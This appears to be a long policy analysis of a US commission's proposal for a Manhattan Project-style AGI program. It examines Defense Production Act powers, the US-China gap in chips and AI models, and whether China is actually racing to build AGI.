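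The act does not give the government a general power to take over a data center. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let the original power to requisition property expire in 1953, along with powers over wages, prices and labor disputes. Most of the remaining powers are temporary and have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

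According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress extended the act to September 30, 2026, in that year's NDAA. The stopgap law then moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), published in late October, predicted that Congress would choose among full-year spending bills, another stopgap and a mixture of the two, and said a partial government shutdown was possible. If the act lapsed, older laws would still support some priority orders for the armed forces but would be a weaker basis for a program built around commercial AI companies.

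A longer extension might come with new limits. The DPA Modernization Act, a House bill, would renew the expiring powers for five years but allow the president to use Title I only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, and *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) proposed attaching it to another House bill. Under the bill, a president who wanted a DX rating for AI would first have to declare a national emergency that the rating would help address. Presidents declare national emergencies fairly often, so the bill would make the commission's idea harder to carry out but still possible.

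### Whether companies needed federal help

The biggest problem with the argument for speed is that private companies were already spending heavily. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up from just over $400 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Defense Production Act since fiscal 2020, less than 2 percent of the four companies' planned spending for 2026. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, but that money would also have to cover chemicals, minerals and missiles.

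These companies spend part of their budgets on ordinary cloud computing rather than AGI, and executives could cut those budgets if investors lost patience. Multiyear federal contracts would be more useful in a downturn, because they would keep construction going when private demand fell. They would also help with secure data centers for classified work, which have few commercial customers. But in 2026 most suppliers were closer to the data-center example in which another tenant is waiting.

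Federal money could also speed up AI development by funding several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project did this when it built plants for different methods of making bomb fuel before anyone knew which would work best. But investors already fund several rival companies pursuing AGI, so the government would add speed this way only if it funded promising research that those companies had neglected. The commissioners did not identify any such research.

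Priority ratings can help with shortages that money cannot quickly fix. AI companies have struggled to get enough electricity, memory chips and advanced processors, and new factories and power plants take years to build. While supply is fixed, a higher bid mostly raises the price. A buyer also has trouble displacing an order that a factory has already accepted, because the factory would have to break its contract with the earlier customer. A DX order requires the factory to make room for it, and the Defense Production Act protects the factory from damages for complying. A project waiting for American-made equipment could save months this way, even if its owner had plenty of money.

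The reply is weaker for chips and memory. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI processors, and South Korean companies make much of the specialized memory used with them. DPAS does not bind factories in other countries, so if Nvidia, the American chip designer, passed a rated order to TSMC, TSMC's factories in Taiwan would have no legal duty to fill it first. The United States also imports many of its largest transformers, and the same limit applies to them. A rating on equipment also cannot get a data center a building permit or a grid connection, both of which the executive branch has tried to speed up by other means.

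If AI companies are already the main customers for a scarce part, giving one of them a DX rating would mostly delay its competitors. That could still speed up AGI if officials picked the company most likely to succeed, but they might instead delay a company that would have built it first. If all the companies received the rating, they would still be competing for the same supply.

Title III is better suited to increasing that supply because it can help pay for new factories, but the commissioners did not ask for it in the AGI proposal. Schadlow (2025) argues in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that the act as a whole has filled gaps in emergencies but has had "mixed results" in making lasting improvements to the defense industry. New factories would also take years to open, which would be too late to help if AGI arrived as soon as the proposal assumes.

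## What the report showed about China's AI capabilities

The argument for a crash program assumes that China is close to AGI. The commission did not estimate how close, but it compared Chinese and American AI in about 26 pages of its technology chapter, drawing mostly on news stories, think-tank studies and hearing testimony.

### Chips

The United States and its partners led in the advanced chips that AI requires. The commission cited an August 2024 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations. Chinese manufacturers also trailed in memory chips and chipmaking equipment.

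China was spending heavily to catch up. The Economist Intelligence Unit put state-led investment in the chip industry at more than $150 billion since 2014, and a government-backed fund raised another $47.5 billion in May 2024. But Chinese companies made only about 1 percent of the country's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

Huawei's Ascend 910B was one of the leading Chinese AI chips. A Huawei executive claimed that, in training language models, it reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that the chip improved on its predecessor by less than Huawei advertised. Huawei had also reduced the number of working cores, probably because of manufacturing flaws or limited factory capacity.

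The commission concluded that China was unlikely to catch up on its own in making high-end AI chips at scale with current technology. It added that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the chips that the commercial market needs. China's armed forces could therefore manage with a limited supply, but a company trying to build AGI probably could not. The commission noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta were building systems with tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips.

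### Compute and cloud

The United States also led in compute, the chips and data-center capacity used to train and run AI models. In cloud computing, where customers rent this capacity remotely, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67 percent of the world market in 2024, compared with about 8 percent for Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. These shares include other cloud services, such as ordinary data storage, so they are only a rough guide to who could train the largest AI model.

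The commission had less direct evidence on computing power. China's industry ministry said in October 2023 that the country ranked second to the United States, but gave no figure for the United States. Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, two analysts of Chinese technology, judged in June 2024 that buying advanced chips on the scale of American companies was "largely out of reach" for Chinese companies.

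Chinese companies could get around part of this shortage by renting chips they could not legally import. iFlytek, a voice-recognition company on a US blacklist, rented access to A100s, and an Australian company set up a cloud service with newer Nvidia chips partly to serve Chinese customers. US export controls did not clearly cover such rentals. A count of the chips inside China would therefore understate what Chinese developers could use.

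### Models

The commission cited three assessments of how far Chinese models lagged. In February 2024 the New York Times reported that more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers considered Chinese companies at least a year behind in generative AI. In April Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said the gap was at least two years. In June Triolo and Schaefer wrote that, by some metrics, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 had reached a level similar to OpenAI's GPT-4.

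The June estimate contradicts the other two less than it seems to, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a Chinese company that matched it 15 months later was still more than a year behind. Tsai's estimate of a two-year lag is harder to reconcile with this, although the Chinese models may have matched GPT-4 on some tests and lagged on others.

The New York Times also reported that Chinese companies relied almost entirely on underlying American systems that anyone could download. This dependence put them behind the companies that made those systems, but it let them catch up cheaply.

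Censorship added to Chinese AI companies' costs. They had to test a model's answers with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and submit thousands more that it would refuse to answer. About half of the questions it would refuse were on political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

A brokerage estimated in September 2023 that China had 40 percent of the world's large language models and the United States 50 percent. But the number of models is a poor measure of the quality of the best one. Baidu's chief executive complained that China had "too many" and was wasting computing power on them.

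### Data

The commission found that each country had some advantages in data. Chinese technology companies see more of what their users do online and offline, and China's surveillance cameras have helped its facial-recognition companies. American companies have better-organized business records, and their data is more varied because many of them have users worldwide.

The commission did not try to determine which advantages matter most for a general-purpose model. Footage of faces in a train station can help train a model to recognize faces, but it is unlikely to improve the model's knowledge of law or physics much. China's advantage in surveillance data is therefore weak evidence that it was close to AGI.

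### Talent and research

The figures on researchers show the clearest movement toward China. They come from MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked where leading AI researchers worked.

| Researchers | Country | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 percent | United States | 65% | 57% |
| Top 2 percent | China | Under 3% | 12% |
| Top 20 percent | United States | 59% | 42% |
| Top 20 percent | China | 11% | 28% |

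The United States still employed almost five times as many of the very best researchers as China, but China's share had at least quadrupled in three years. China had also created more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programs since 2018, and most of their graduates would have been too junior to appear in the 2022 figures.

Chinese researchers published 575,258 AI articles, compared with 359,415 by American researchers, but other researchers cited the American work more often. If the commission's totals cover the same set of articles, American articles averaged about 37 citations and Chinese articles about 15. The commission warned against judging progress by the number of articles, partly because China had the world's highest retraction rate for papers.

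### Military use

The main evidence on military AI was a CSET study of almost 2,000 contracts that China's armed forces awarded between April and November 2020. The analysts found that 119 of them, about 6 percent, appeared directly related to AI. Of these, the largest group (38 percent) was for autonomous vehicles, 17 percent were for intelligence and surveillance systems, and only five contracts were for command and control.

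The commission called this a dated snapshot, since it left out classified purchases and predated ChatGPT. It also gave newer examples, such as a rifle-mounted robot dog that Chinese troops displayed at an exercise in May 2024. This is good evidence that the Chinese military wanted AI, but these systems do specific jobs and none requires AGI.

### What "neck-and-neck" meant

A key finding of the chapter is that the United States and China were "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies as a group, with the leader varying by technology. The chapter examines AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. China was far ahead in batteries and an early leader in quantum communications, while the United States led in much of biotechnology and appeared to lead in the rest of quantum technology.

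The commission listed the building blocks of AI as chips, computing power, models and data, and wrote that the United States led in most of them. This is consistent with the two countries being level overall, because a country can be ahead in one field and behind in others.

The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* opens with the AGI proposal and then quotes the "neck and neck" finding before mentioning any other technology, so a reader would naturally think the countries were level in AI. The next sentence reports that the United States led in AI models, but the opening describes a program "to take the lead". The commission was partly responsible for the confusion, because its chapter found the United States already ahead in AI but listed a proposal to race for AGI as the first recommendation.

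### The technical errors

Lovely argued that the commission's technical mistakes showed a worrying lack of expertise. He cited "ChatGPT-3", the description of OpenAI as "a closed model", a claim that generative models "transmit algorithms into text", and places where the commission confused ChatGPT, a product, with the models that run it. All of these errors are in the chapter.

Most of these errors are easy to correct without changing the argument. The commission wrote "ChatGPT-3" instead of "ChatGPT" in a passage about how OpenAI surprised China's AI industry in late 2022, but the passage is otherwise sound. The commission also called OpenAI "a closed model," but it correctly explained that the company could cut off Chinese users in July 2024 because it had not released its models for download. The sentence about algorithms is a garbled definition, and nothing else depends on it.

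The confusion about ChatGPT matters a little more. The commission wrote that Chinese chatbots performed worse than ChatGPT in early 2023, but OpenAI added the much stronger GPT-4 to ChatGPT that March, so a reader cannot tell how far behind the Chinese chatbots were without knowing which model the testers used. The United States was ahead either way, and the estimates of one and two years came from other people.

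The commission also made an arithmetic error that Lovely did not mention. It counted 33, 28 and 22 groups of overseas data centers for China's three largest cloud companies but gave the total as 81 instead of 83. Lovely incorrectly wrote that the report had 344 endnotes, when this chapter alone has more than 600.

These mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the text closely, but they do not overturn its conclusion that the United States led. The age of the evidence is a bigger problem. The commission finished its report in October 2024, but the model comparisons dated from the first half of that year or earlier, and the military contracts were from 2020. The AI section also did not mention DeepSeek. In February, a CSET witness had told the commissioners that policymakers needed "accurate, evidence-based assessments" of China's technological power.

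### DeepSeek and the gap since 2024

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, two months after the commission published its report. DeepSeek claimed that the model, which reasons in steps, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. R1 has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But they consider two Chinese models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the programming tasks that customers pay American companies for.

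Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score for each model. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. The gap had widened slightly from about three months, or 7 points, in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Epoch compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Some American companies release open models, but the strongest open models in Epoch's table are Chinese, so the result is a reasonable guide to the gap between the countries. Epoch's scores can also be used to compare three Chinese models directly with leading American models that were already available.

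| Chinese model | Score | American model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142.2 | o3, April 2025 | 147.3 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 157.7 | 6.1 |

The Chinese models improved by more than 9 points in 11 months, but the American ones improved by about as much. The differences between the three gaps are too small to show a trend, because the uncertainty in each score is several points wide.

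Epoch's figures also suggest that a lead in chips does not guarantee an equal lead in models. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took less than a tenth as much computing to train as GPT-5, from August 2025, yet it scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. The Chinese developers also benefited from coming later, because they could use published methods and perhaps train on the answers of American models.

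A narrower test showed a similar lag. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.

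The institute also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best models at such attacks. However, V4-Pro cost only about $1.19 per run, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

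AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch found that the gap had widened slightly, but the two findings don't contradict each other because the groups used different tests and starting dates. AISI also warned that its results apply only to cyber skills and do not predict whether open models will match the large gains that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

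A later test suggests that Chinese models had not yet matched American ones. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British institute and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models.

The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost half. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when models are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching an American model from only 3.4 months earlier. By then,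 the best American model scored 60.

In 2024, the commission's sources mostly said China was one or two years behind in AI. The best evidence in 2026 put leading Chinese models several months behind. Subtracting one estimate from the other would be misleading, because the first came from interviews and the second from tests. Even so, Kuiken's warning that China's progress could surprise Americans proved well founded. "Neck-and-neck" would still have been a poor description of frontier AI in 2026, since Chinese models remained behind.

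Lovely compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the Americans had dozens. By contrast, later evidence on AI models showed that China was closer to the United States than most of the commission's sources had said. However, Lovely mainly doubted that China was racing to build AGI, and test scores cannot show whether it was.

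## Whether China was racing to build AGI

Martina and Tong (2024) did not challenge Helberg's claim that "China is racing towards AGI" in their 300-word Reuters story. Lovely complained that far more people would read that story than the report. Helberg's claim is hard to check because it could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Possible meaning | Evidence that would support it |
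|---|---|
| China wants to lead the world in AI | Official plans, speeches and budgets |
| Some Chinese companies want to build AGI | Statements by executives, with research and spending to match |
| The Chinese state directs and funds an AGI effort | Orders, money or chips that officials give to laboratories for that purpose |
| China is trying to reach AGI before the United States | A deadline, or signs that officials give up other goals for speed |

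China clearly wants to lead in AI, but so would most large countries, and that ambition alone wouldn't justify a crash program. The ambitions of Chinese companies matter more, because one of them could reach AGI without a government plan and the Communist Party could then take control of it. The case for an American Manhattan Project is strongest if the Chinese state already has an AGI project, or if its leaders are determined to build AGI first.

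### What the commission wrote about China's intentions

Lovely searched the report for the best evidence for Helberg's claim. He found that AGI comes up only where the commission recommends racing to build it. He also found little about Chinese intentions beyond a wish for an AI industry that could withstand American restrictions. The USCC technology chapter supports his first finding, since its pages on AI never mention AGI.

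Lovely acknowledged that China might be rushing to build AGI, but he asked why the commissioners would have left out solid evidence if they had it. Helberg did not respond to Lovely's request for comment.

The chapter contains good evidence that China wants to lead in AI. Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" when Google's AlphaGo program beat the top Chinese player of the board game Go in May 2017. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. The commission also described earlier state programs, including Project 596, which produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964. The Chinese government has run crash programs before, but the commission did not report that China had started one for AGI.

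### What was known in 2024

In the 2017 plan, the State Council said China should become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry, which Lovely put at about $190 billion in today's dollars. He cited market forecasts for 2030 of $155 billion for China, $224 billion for the United States and $827 billion for the world. If China hit its target, its AI industry would be a little larger than forecasters expected but still smaller than America's. Lovely concluded that the State Council was aiming for ordinary industrial growth.

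The comparison is rough because the trillion yuan covers only the core AI industry, and market forecasters may count different products. The State Council set a separate target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries. But neither target resembles what a government would expect from machines that outperform people at every task. A bigger problem is that the State Council wrote the plan before large language models existed, so it is poor evidence of how Chinese leaders saw AGI in 2024.

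Lovely also pointed to Chinese policy on AI safety. The 2017 plan includes a goal of comprehensive AI laws and ethical rules by 2030. In July 2024 the Communist Party released a document that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered the clearest sign yet that safety worries had reached the top leadership. A few days before the commission's report came out, Xi Jinping reportedly told President Biden in Peru that he wanted more cooperation on AI, which he compared to climate change as a global challenge.

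The commission covered some of this record in its chapter but was less impressed by it. China attended the British AI safety summit in 2023, supported an American-led United Nations resolution in March 2024 and met American officials in Geneva that May. But it did not support an American-led declaration on the military use of AI, and the commission described China's engagement as "surface-level". A government can also worry about AI safety and still race. American officials, for example, promoted safety talks in the same years that they restricted chip exports to stay ahead of China.

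The most direct testimony that China was not racing to build AGI came from Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcast host who had met investors, officials and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai. The pseudonymous writer Gwern summarized Hsu's account in a comment on Lovely's article, and Lovely reprinted the summary. Gwern thought the account deserved attention because Hsu had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West and did not tend to understate China's abilities.

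According to Gwern's summary, Chinese researchers avoid daring leaps in favor of incremental work that others will cite, but they do excellent follow-up research once the government sets a clear target. Nobody wanted to propose spending a billion dollars to train one model without explicit approval from top leaders, who were more concerned with chips, Taiwan and demographics. The people Hsu met expected China to be a fast follower, copying and scaling other countries' breakthroughs. Gwern compared this to BYD, the Chinese carmaker that competes with Tesla on cost. He concluded that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project".

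This evidence is useful but thirdhand. People in China talked to Hsu, Hsu described the conversations on his podcast, and Gwern condensed them, partly in his own words. The people Hsu met might also not have known about a secret program. But a program big enough to compete with American companies would need many of China's best engineers, and investors and researchers in the country's two main technology centers would probably have noticed them leaving.

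### The case for assuming a race

Someone who shares Helberg's view could argue that published documents are a poor guide to what an authoritarian government does in secret. In its list of key recommendations, the USCC complained of China's "increasing lack of transparency". The commissioners received classified briefings and can put sensitive findings in a classified annex, so Helberg may have known things he could not publish. In their letter to Congress, the chairman and vice chair gave a partial list of the briefings' subjects, which includes Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's overhead surveillance but not AI.

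The technology chapter contains an example of how official figures can understate China's spending. China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 listed about $84 million a year for quantum research nationwide. But according to Chinese media, a single laboratory in Hefei received $1.06 billion in 2017, and an unconfirmed report put its planned funding at another $2.95 billion a year until 2022. If the government spent that much more on quantum research than its plan suggested, it could do the same with AGI.

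The commission also gave reasons to take Chinese plans at face value. It wrote that the Communist Party "has clearly articulated and publicly stated its priorities in emerging technologies". It cited a Hong Kong newspaper's claim that China had met or exceeded 86 percent of the targets in Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015. The Party usually publicizes its technology goals because it wants local officials, banks and companies to work toward them. To keep an AGI program secret, it would have to give up this publicity and hide a very large amount of equipment and electricity use.

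The hawks also point to large state investment, because anyone building AGI would need chips, power and data centers, whatever officials say these are for. By June 2024, the Chinese government had put about $6.2 billion into a plan to build data centers in the country's west, and companies and other sources had added more than $28.4 billion. Officials also wanted to increase national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that about 60 percent of the financing for Chinese science and technology came from government-related sources. With this much influence, the Party could quickly turn existing laboratories and data centers toward AGI. Hsu's account supports this worry, since he thought Chinese scientists did their best work once the government gave them a target.

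But the same data centers can run factories, shopping sites and police cameras, so building them does not show that China wants AGI. Officials also spread computing power among many users, whereas a crash program would concentrate it in a few laboratories. At least 16 local governments pooled scarce advanced chips in state-run data centers and gave companies coupons for discounted computing time there. The commission also quoted researchers who found that most of the government's investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions".

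The hawks' last argument is that proof may come too late, which is a reason to follow Kuiken's advice and assume that China could surprise the United States. The original Manhattan Project is a precedent. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the American government started its own program without waiting for proof. Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, but Roosevelt could not have known that at the time.

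Gwern used the same history to argue against the hawks. Allied investigators had established by the end of 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb program, but the Americans continued theirs. A government can have good reason to start a crash program because it suspects a rival has one, and then fail to stop when the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

The United States could also have paid for better information first. In the last of its ten key recommendations, the commission asked the director of national intelligence to report within 180 days on how well American agencies could detect Chinese preparations for war, such as stockpiling food and fuel. It did not ask for a similar study of Chinese work on AGI in any of the ten. Such a study would have cost far less than the AGI proposal and would have tested one of the proposal's main premises.

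### Chinese companies and state plans since 2025

It is now clear that some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all stated that goal. It adds that these companies have much less money to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

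Zhipu is a small company, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $52 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. But that averages about $17 billion a year, no more than a fifth of the average spent by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google in 2025.

Spending on data centers could also be the wrong measure of China's effort to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that AGI has to interact with the physical world. If Chinese laboratories followed this approach, they would need more robots and fewer giant data centers than American ones, and American analysts who counted chips could miss a serious effort. The Chinese government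 supports Zhu's institute, so it does fund some research aimed at AGI, though a research institute is far short of a national crash program.

China's main policy documents give AGI a small role. Premier Li Qiang announced the "AI+" initiative in March 2024, and the government published a detailed plan for it in 2025. According to Transformer, the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through Chinese industry, mainly to help the economy and deal with demographic problems. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, the government says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This shows official interest in AGI, but with no deadline and no mention of beating the United States. It is also unclear how ambitious the goal is because, as Luong explained in her paper for the commission, Chinese officials often use the term to mean broadly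 capable AI.

China's economic planning agency described AI in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, as a transformative technology like the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country that sees AI this way will care most about how many of its factories and offices use it, though its leaders would care much more about who got it first if they saw it as a weapon like the atomic bomb.

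Transformer's strongest evidence that the Chinese state is not racing to build AGI is that the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led effort. The commission did describe a national network meant to pool and allocate capacity from data centers across China, but the network is supposed to serve many kinds of users. According to Transformer, no laboratory has received a large share of the country's chips to build AGI.

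Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds evidence from China's restrictions on foreign chips. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying them. Remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggested that Nvidia had sold none there. If Chinese leaders wanted AGI as soon as possible, they would presumably have let their laboratories buy every advanced chip they could. They may be protecting Chinese chipmakers so that the country can later compete without American suppliers. That would be consistent with a long contest, but accepting delays now is hard to reconcile with a race to be first.

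Graylin argues that Chinese AI companies mostly compete with one another. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, gets more than 60 percent of its revenue from systems that businesses run on their own computers. MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. He also says that neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. If so, DeepSeek's success was not the product of a state plan, but the US government's lack of knowledge would support Kuiken's warning that intelligence agencies could miss a Chinese advance.

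Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, which gives him close knowledge of the industry and perhaps a preference for keeping trade open. He still concedes to the hawks that the Chinese state can direct private companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and that it has already pushed some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips. He also concedes that American policymakers may have intelligence that the public hasn't seen.

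Some advocates of racing, such as Aschenbrenner, expected the Communist Party to take AGI more seriously as the technology improved. Evidence that Beijing was not racing in 2024 or 2026 does not refute this forecast, and the reference to AGI in the Five-Year Plan could be an early sign that it was right. The forecast is a reason to watch China closely, but it does not support Helberg's claim that the race had already begun.

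The public evidence therefore supports the weaker versions of his claim. China wants to lead in AI, some of its companies want to build AGI, and the state pays for some research toward it. There is little public evidence of a large state-directed AGI project, and even less that Chinese leaders are trying to build AGI before the United States does.

### Why China's intentions matter to the argument

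Race framing presents AI policy as a contest with China that one side must win by building AGI first. It holds that if China will build AGI whatever the United States does, American restraint only gives China the lead. Graylin compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing no matter what the other does. He thinks a stag hunt is a better model, at least for commercial AI. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together or a hare each if they work alone, so each should go for the stag only if he expects the other to join him.

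A simple example shows why the choice of game matters. The numbers below are invented scores for the United States, and higher is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

With these scores, the United States should race if China is racing and hold back if China is holding back. Racing is the better choice only if the chance that China will race is more than 50 percent, so it matters a great deal whether Helberg was right. Now suppose the winner would gain lasting power, so that racing alone would give the United States a score of 5 instead of 3. The United States would then do better by racing whatever China did, and Helberg's claim would hardly matter. Some hawks may worry little about the weak evidence on Chinese intentions because they already believe the winner would gain lasting power.

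The example also shows how race framing can be self-fulfilling. If the chance of China racing is 20 percent, the scores in the table give the United States an average of 3.4 for holding back and 2.8 for racing. But if the United States announces a Manhattan Project anyway, and the announcement raises that chance to 90 percent, the averages fall to 1.3 for holding back and 2.1 for racing. The program's supporters could then say they had been right, because racing had become the better choice. Yet the country would be worse off than if it had never announced the program.

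Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes this objection to the idea of a race for decisive advantage, which he calls a "dangerous fiction". Lovely made a similar point in 2024, writing that only one superpower had a government commission publicly calling for a militarized race to superintelligent AI. There is some evidence that American announcements affect the debate in China. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was then at a conference in Shanghai, where one Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

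A single remark is weak support, and the hawks can reply that American companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Chinese leaders could see that spending and might have reacted to it with or without a federal program. Still, they would draw different conclusions about how the United States meant to use AGI from a government project named after the atomic bomb. Such a project would also make it easier for Chinese officials to justify their own.

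### Beijing's reaction to the proposal

China Daily, the Party's main English-language newspaper, covered the report nine days after its release. *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024) mentioned the "Manhattan Project-like" AGI initiative near the top but gave more space to the recommendation that Congress revoke China's normal trade status.

The article quotes only one person on the AGI proposal, Anthony Moretti, an American at Robert Morris University in Pennsylvania. He said the United States had come to treat almost all Chinese technology as a security threat, which left no room for cooperation. He also thought the report as a whole made the United States look defensive. Yang Nan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, discussed only trade, and the article quotes no Chinese official.

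The article is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders thought. China Daily writes for foreigners, and a government alarmed by the proposal might prefer to present it as a sign of American weakness. The commission also had no power to start the program, so Beijing had little reason to respond until Congress acted. The proposal alone did not lead the newspaper to call for a Chinese AGI program, but an actual American program could get a stronger response.

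### The missile gap

Lovely's comparison with the missile gap is mainly about how a claim can shape policy before anyone checks it. The mistaken warning about Soviet missiles helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960 and was used to justify a large military buildup. Lovely saw the same pattern in Helberg's remark. He also noted that OpenAI's chief lobbyist had told a Washington think tank a week earlier that the country faced a "compute gap".

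In the missile gap scare, Americans overestimated how many intercontinental missiles a real Soviet program had produced, whereas Helberg's critics dispute whether the Chinese government is trying to win a race to AGI at all. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the overestimate by boasting about missile production. China's AI plans contain no comparable boast about AGI, so Americans who believe China is racing to build it are relying more on their own inferences.

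The question would also be harder to settle today. Satellite photographs had largely disproved the missile gap by late 1961. A satellite can find a large data center, but the building looks the same from above whether it is used to train an AGI or to recommend videos.

A false alarm can be followed by a real arms race. The United States kept building missiles after it learned that it was not behind the Soviet Union, and by about 1970 the Soviets had overtaken it in intercontinental missiles. The American buildup was probably only part of the cause, because the Soviets had other reasons for theirs, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

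### Who gains from race framing

Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author was preparing with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. It traces American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan, and argues that technology companies have since used those fears to ask for money and lighter regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

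Defense contractors used the same argument. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. After publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. By 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion.

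Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly made the claim closest to Helberg's in 2017, seven years before the commission's report. According to a New Yorker story that Transformer cites, he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official reportedly concluded later that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

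These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make the claim false. A company that sells AI to the Pentagon would gain from the claim whether or not it was true. Companies have also used race framing to support opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which wants to sell those chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Trump administration also spoke of a race, while some of its officials rejected the idea that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, a goal that does not require AGI.

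Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded CSET and RAND. Transformer lists both among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI.

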